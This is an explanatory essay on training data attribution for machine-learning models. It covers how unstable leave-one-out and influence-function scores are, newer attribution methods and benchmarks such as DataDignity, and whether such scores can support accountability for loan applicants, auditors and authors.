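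The paper's remaining proposal concerns how people reason with such tools and their mental models, meaning their ideas of why a model behaves as it does. A developer who suspects wrong labels may look only for those, and a tool that adapts to her hypothesis could make it harder for her to notice that she is mistaken. The tool might work better if it started with her preferred repair and then showed her how an alternative compares.

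The survey participants wanted a varied set of examples that was still small enough to manage. User tests of dataset explanations offer some guidance on how much to show. The 2026 study by Anik and Bunt found that people preferred detail and felt they had learned more when it was revealed in stages, though feeling this doesn't mean they would find the bug.

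## What attribution can and cannot support when someone must answer for a model

Nguyen and colleagues focus on developers in their 2024 paper, where they discuss reliability at length but hardly mention accountability. They come closer to accountability in their other papers, which matter here because people other than developers also have reasons to ask about training data when a model does something wrong.

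A developer may want to trace a fault and correct it. Someone whose loan application a bank's model rejected may want to contest the decision. An auditor may want to trace an output to its source, and so may a novelist who suspects a chatbot is reproducing her book.

These people can tolerate very different amounts of error. The developer can change the data, retrain the model and see whether the fault goes away, so a misleading score mostly wastes her time. The loan applicant can't retrain the bank's model, and the bank has a strong incentive to dispute what she finds. The novelist may not need to know about influence if she can show that the chatbot's text matches hers.

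In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could contest a decision if the training data behind it turn out to be noisy or of poor quality. The rest of the paper gives reasons to be careful about this.

### The same data can produce different models

Training a deep network usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The leave-one-out effect therefore changes from one retraining to the next, because the measured change in loss reflects both the missing example and the randomness in training. Nguyen and colleagues treat the trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that the data could have produced (in Bayesian terms, a posterior). The attribution score is then a random quantity with a mean and a variance.

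Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at about 30% and rejects her. The bank retrains it from five random starting points, each time with and without a particular record, and notes how many percentage points her risk changes when the record is missing. (The usual score would use the loss, but that requires the right answer, and nobody knows whether she would have repaid.)

| Missing record | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
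|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0.7 |
| B | −12 | +9 | −10 | +8 | −15 | −4 | 11.6 |

On average, each record adds 4 points to the applicant's risk. Record A's effect is fairly consistent across runs, but record B might have no real effect. Someone who saw only run 1 would think B was three times as harmful as A, and someone who saw only run 2 would think B had lowered her risk. An ordinary t-test, which compares the mean with its uncertainty, gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for A and 0.48 for B, so she could base an argument on A but not on B.

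The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with two image-recognition tasks. The easier one used three kinds of handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, with 150 training images and 900 test images, or 135,000 pairs of training and test images. The other used 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for 250,000 pairs. They trained a small network from ten starting points with and without each training image, and kept five versions from late in each run, which gave them 50 models per condition.

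The p-values for the true leave-one-out effects averaged 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting point was the larger source of noise. The effects were also noisier in bigger networks. With a fixed starting point, adding one layer raised the average on the digits from 0.025 to 0.37, and using a vision transformer, a more complex type of network, raised it to 0.79.

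On the digits, none of the quick estimation methods tested, including influence functions, produced average scores that correlated with the true average effects. The scores corresponded more closely to the effect of taking one extra training step on an example, which changes the model much less than retraining does. One method, Grad-Cos, gave very stable scores even where the true effects were unstable, which the researchers call overconfident. For most methods, however, the scores varied more where the true effects varied more. A developer might therefore be able to use a quick estimate to detect that a score is noisy, even if she can't use it to identify which record matters.

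Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for pairs of training example and prediction where the effect is clearly larger than the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Finding them reliably requires the repeated retraining that influence functions were meant to avoid. A bank could perhaps afford this for one disputed decision and a few suspect records, but an applicant could not do it.

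### How strong is the warning?

The experiments were tiny by modern standards because retraining without each of 150 digits, from ten starting points each, takes about 1,500 runs. A single example usually matters less in a larger dataset, which should make its effect harder to detect, but in these experiments the noise first rose and then fell as the dataset grew. Groups of examples should be easier to separate from noise because their effects are larger, as some of the surveyed developers expected.

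The significance test is open to question too. Its statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{\tau}}{\sqrt{s^2/T^2}},$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the average effect, $T$ is 50, and $s^2$ is the variance of the effect over all 2,500 ways of pairing a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Dividing by 2,500 treats every pairing as a separate experiment, although there are only 50 models on each side. If those models were independent, the right divisor would be 50, so the test makes the uncertainty in the average look about seven times too small. The five versions from one run also resemble each other, which makes the true uncertainty larger still. Taken alone, this error makes effects look more significant than they are and so strengthens the paper's warning.

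But the design also has the opposite effect. The researchers used the same ten starting points with and without the example, so much of the random variation cancels out in the average difference, but $s^2$ still includes all of it. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that this matters, because the p-values averaged 0.69, while a valid test would give an average of 0.5 even for examples with no effect. The p-values are therefore only a rough guide. It is safer to rely on the finding that an example's effect was often smaller than its standard deviation, which doesn't depend on the test. That finding is also what matters to anyone who can compare only one model trained with the example and one trained without it.

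### What has improved since

Later work has improved the estimates. An existing method called EKFAC approximates the Hessian quickly but leaves an error that more computing can't remove. An older iterative method can in principle remove the error but may take thousands of steps. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used EKFAC to guide the iterative method, which cut the steps to hundreds. The rank correlation between the resulting scores and the results of real retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and often reached 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained models. On a convolutional network, a common design for images, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC alone.

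Developers can use a moderately accurate ranking to decide what to check first. It is less useful to the loan applicant. At a correlation of 0.6, many individual records are still in the wrong place in the ranking. Averaging over several models also shows what the bank's training procedure tends to do, but one particular model rejected her.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, stay closer to that one model. They randomly vary its parameters in a small region around their trained values and record the loss on a training example and on the test example each time. The influence is then

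$$\text{BIF}(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_{\text{train}};\theta),\, L(z_{\text{test}};\theta)\big),$$

the negative covariance of the two losses. If they rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the test example. The method needs no Hessian, works on models with billions of parameters, and predicts retraining about as well as the best influence functions. But sampling from the region properly is difficult, and there is no settled way to choose how large it should be. Two experts in a dispute could choose differently and get different scores for the same record.

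An outside auditor may have the finished model but no record of how the company trained it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, rather than what the example did during training. They train the model a little further, average the results, and compare attribution methods against that average. Simple gradient methods sometimes approximated it well but got worse as the extra training went on, while influence functions were steadier but less accurate. An auditor can assess this sensitivity without the training record, but it does not prove what caused a past decision.

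Other researchers have changed what the score measures. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, for example, directly addresses the 2023 paper's point about randomness. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group of examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them, and they describe the 2023 paper's view as complementary to theirs. Once the model is trained, their score doesn't depend on the examples' labels or show whether the group pushed the prediction up or down. It could show the applicant which records the bank's model relies on for people like her, but not that one of them counted against her because it was mislabelled.

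### Influence, support and resemblance

All of these methods aim at causal influence, the difference that a training example makes to the model. People who want to trace an output to its source are often looking for something else, such as text that supports the output. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that a town's bridge opened in 1931. A local newspaper article that gives the date supports the answer, but removing it might change nothing if fifty other pages also give the date. A tourist brochure about the bridge that leaves out the date resembles the answer without supporting it. A quiz about other bridges may have influenced the answer by teaching the chatbot to reply with a year, even though it never mentions this bridge.

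*DataDignity*, a Microsoft study, tests whether software can distinguish documents that support a model's answer from documents that only look similar. The researchers generated 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, so that the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. They then trained nine language models further on these articles and asked five short questions about each article. The collection also included paraphrases, which count as valid sources, and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that relied on resemblance would rank the anti-documents highly.

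The main measure, Recall@10, is the share of answers for which a valid source appears among the ten highest-ranked documents. Averaged over all models and types of question, the best ordinary search methods reached 37.3%, and a scoring model that the researchers trained reached 52.2%. (On its *DataDignity* web page, Microsoft gives 35.0% for the search methods, from a comparison of seven instead of eleven.) The scoring model found a valid source for 77.2% of answers to plainly worded questions, but for only 17.7% of answers to indirect ones.

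An auditor could use this to shorten a search, but half the time she would find no valid source in the ten documents she read. The test is also easier than a real audit in some ways, because the researchers had the full set of candidate documents and trained the scoring model on answers whose sources they already knew. Counting paraphrases as valid makes sense for checking facts but is less useful to the novelist, who needs to know whether the text came from her book or from someone's summary of it. The researchers warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an output, and against using the system to assign legal responsibility automatically.

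In *Un-Attributability*, a study that Oh and Nguyen jointly supervised, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked which outputs have no similar text in the training data, which Nguyen describes as reversing the attribution question. They divided the training text of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, into short passages and indexed them by meaning. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest passages and compared them with the output in more detail. They then divided the best match's score by the corresponding score for human writing that is not in the training data. They call an output novel if this ratio is below 1, which means that the output is less similar to the training data than the human text is.

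Models trained to follow instructions generally gave more novel answers than their base versions. For example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of the largest SmolLM2 model replied that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while the instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The benchmark counted both answers as correct, although they give nearly opposite advice, so some of the novelty may be error.

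It would be risky for a company to cite a low score as evidence that its model did not copy anyone, as another of the study's examples shows. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-trained model answered that as an AI it had no such personal experiences, and the reply scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues point out that models can learn such replies explicitly in the later stage of training. The researchers searched only the text from the earlier stage, so a reply can count as novel even if somebody taught it to the model on purpose. In a later version of the paper, they warn that the scores are not suitable for claims about copyright or where data came from.

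The method also requires an index, which took about 8,000 hours to build on a high-end graphics processor. Searching the index takes little computing, and the researchers have released it for others to use. A company could build such an index for its own data and let outsiders search it, but the novelist couldn't use the method without the company's help.

### Building attribution in

Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, now proposes to avoid much of this tracing by keeping knowledge in external modules that people can read and edit, and leaving reasoning to the model. The group calls this "training data attribution by design". It compares the approach to the separation of code from data in the 1960s, which it says made the modern software industry possible. If a chatbot took the date of the bridge from a module, the module would show where the date came from, and people could correct or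 delete it without retraining the model.

This is still a research aim, and the group's description of it includes no results. The closest method in wide use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant documents along with a question and can cite them. That makes the idea plausible, but a model can cite a document and still answer from what it learned in training, especially if the two disagree. Nguyen and Oh co-wrote a 2024 paper on how language models behave in such conflicts.

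Knowledge is also harder to separate from reasoning in some cases than in others. A date fits easily into a module, but a lender's model may have learned from thousands of past decisions to rate applicants from one district as riskier, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as knowledge or reasoning. The reasoning part needs training data too, and tracing faults to those data would still require ordinary attribution. The proposal therefore looks more promising for an auditor checking facts than for an applicant who suspects bias.

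### What a score leaves open

Even a perfect attribution method needs access to the training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, note that commercial services don't disclose their training data. Access is also a problem in the loan case, because the influential records describe other customers, who may not want the applicant to see them.

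The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It also entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including many about credit and jobs. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. None of these provisions explicitly requires a company to identify the training examples behind a particular output.

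Access would still not settle whether anyone did anything wrong. Record A might accurately describe a customer who failed to repay, in which case the bank meant the model to use it in decisions like this one. To contest the decision, the applicant would have to show that the record was false, that the bank had no right to use it, or that it was unfair to judge her by it. She can use attribution to find which records to examine, but the standard for judging them has to come from law or the bank's own rules.

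Wührl and colleagues argue that writers, publishers, online platforms, AI companies and readers want different and sometimes conflicting things from attribution, so no single technical solution can suit them all. A writer may want payment or recognition, while a reader may only want to check a claim. Common facts, such as the colour of grass, need no source. The researchers propose that the parties negotiate what attribution should do in each area before anyone builds it. This extends the case for starting from users to people the 2024 study did not interview.

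An attribution score also does not identify who is responsible. If a medical model misses a growth disorder because a child's height was entered in the wrong units in its training data, the nurse who entered it, the clinic that supplied the records, the company that trained the model without checking them and the hospital that relied on the model may all share the blame. To divide it, an investigator would need to know what each knew and what each had a duty to check.
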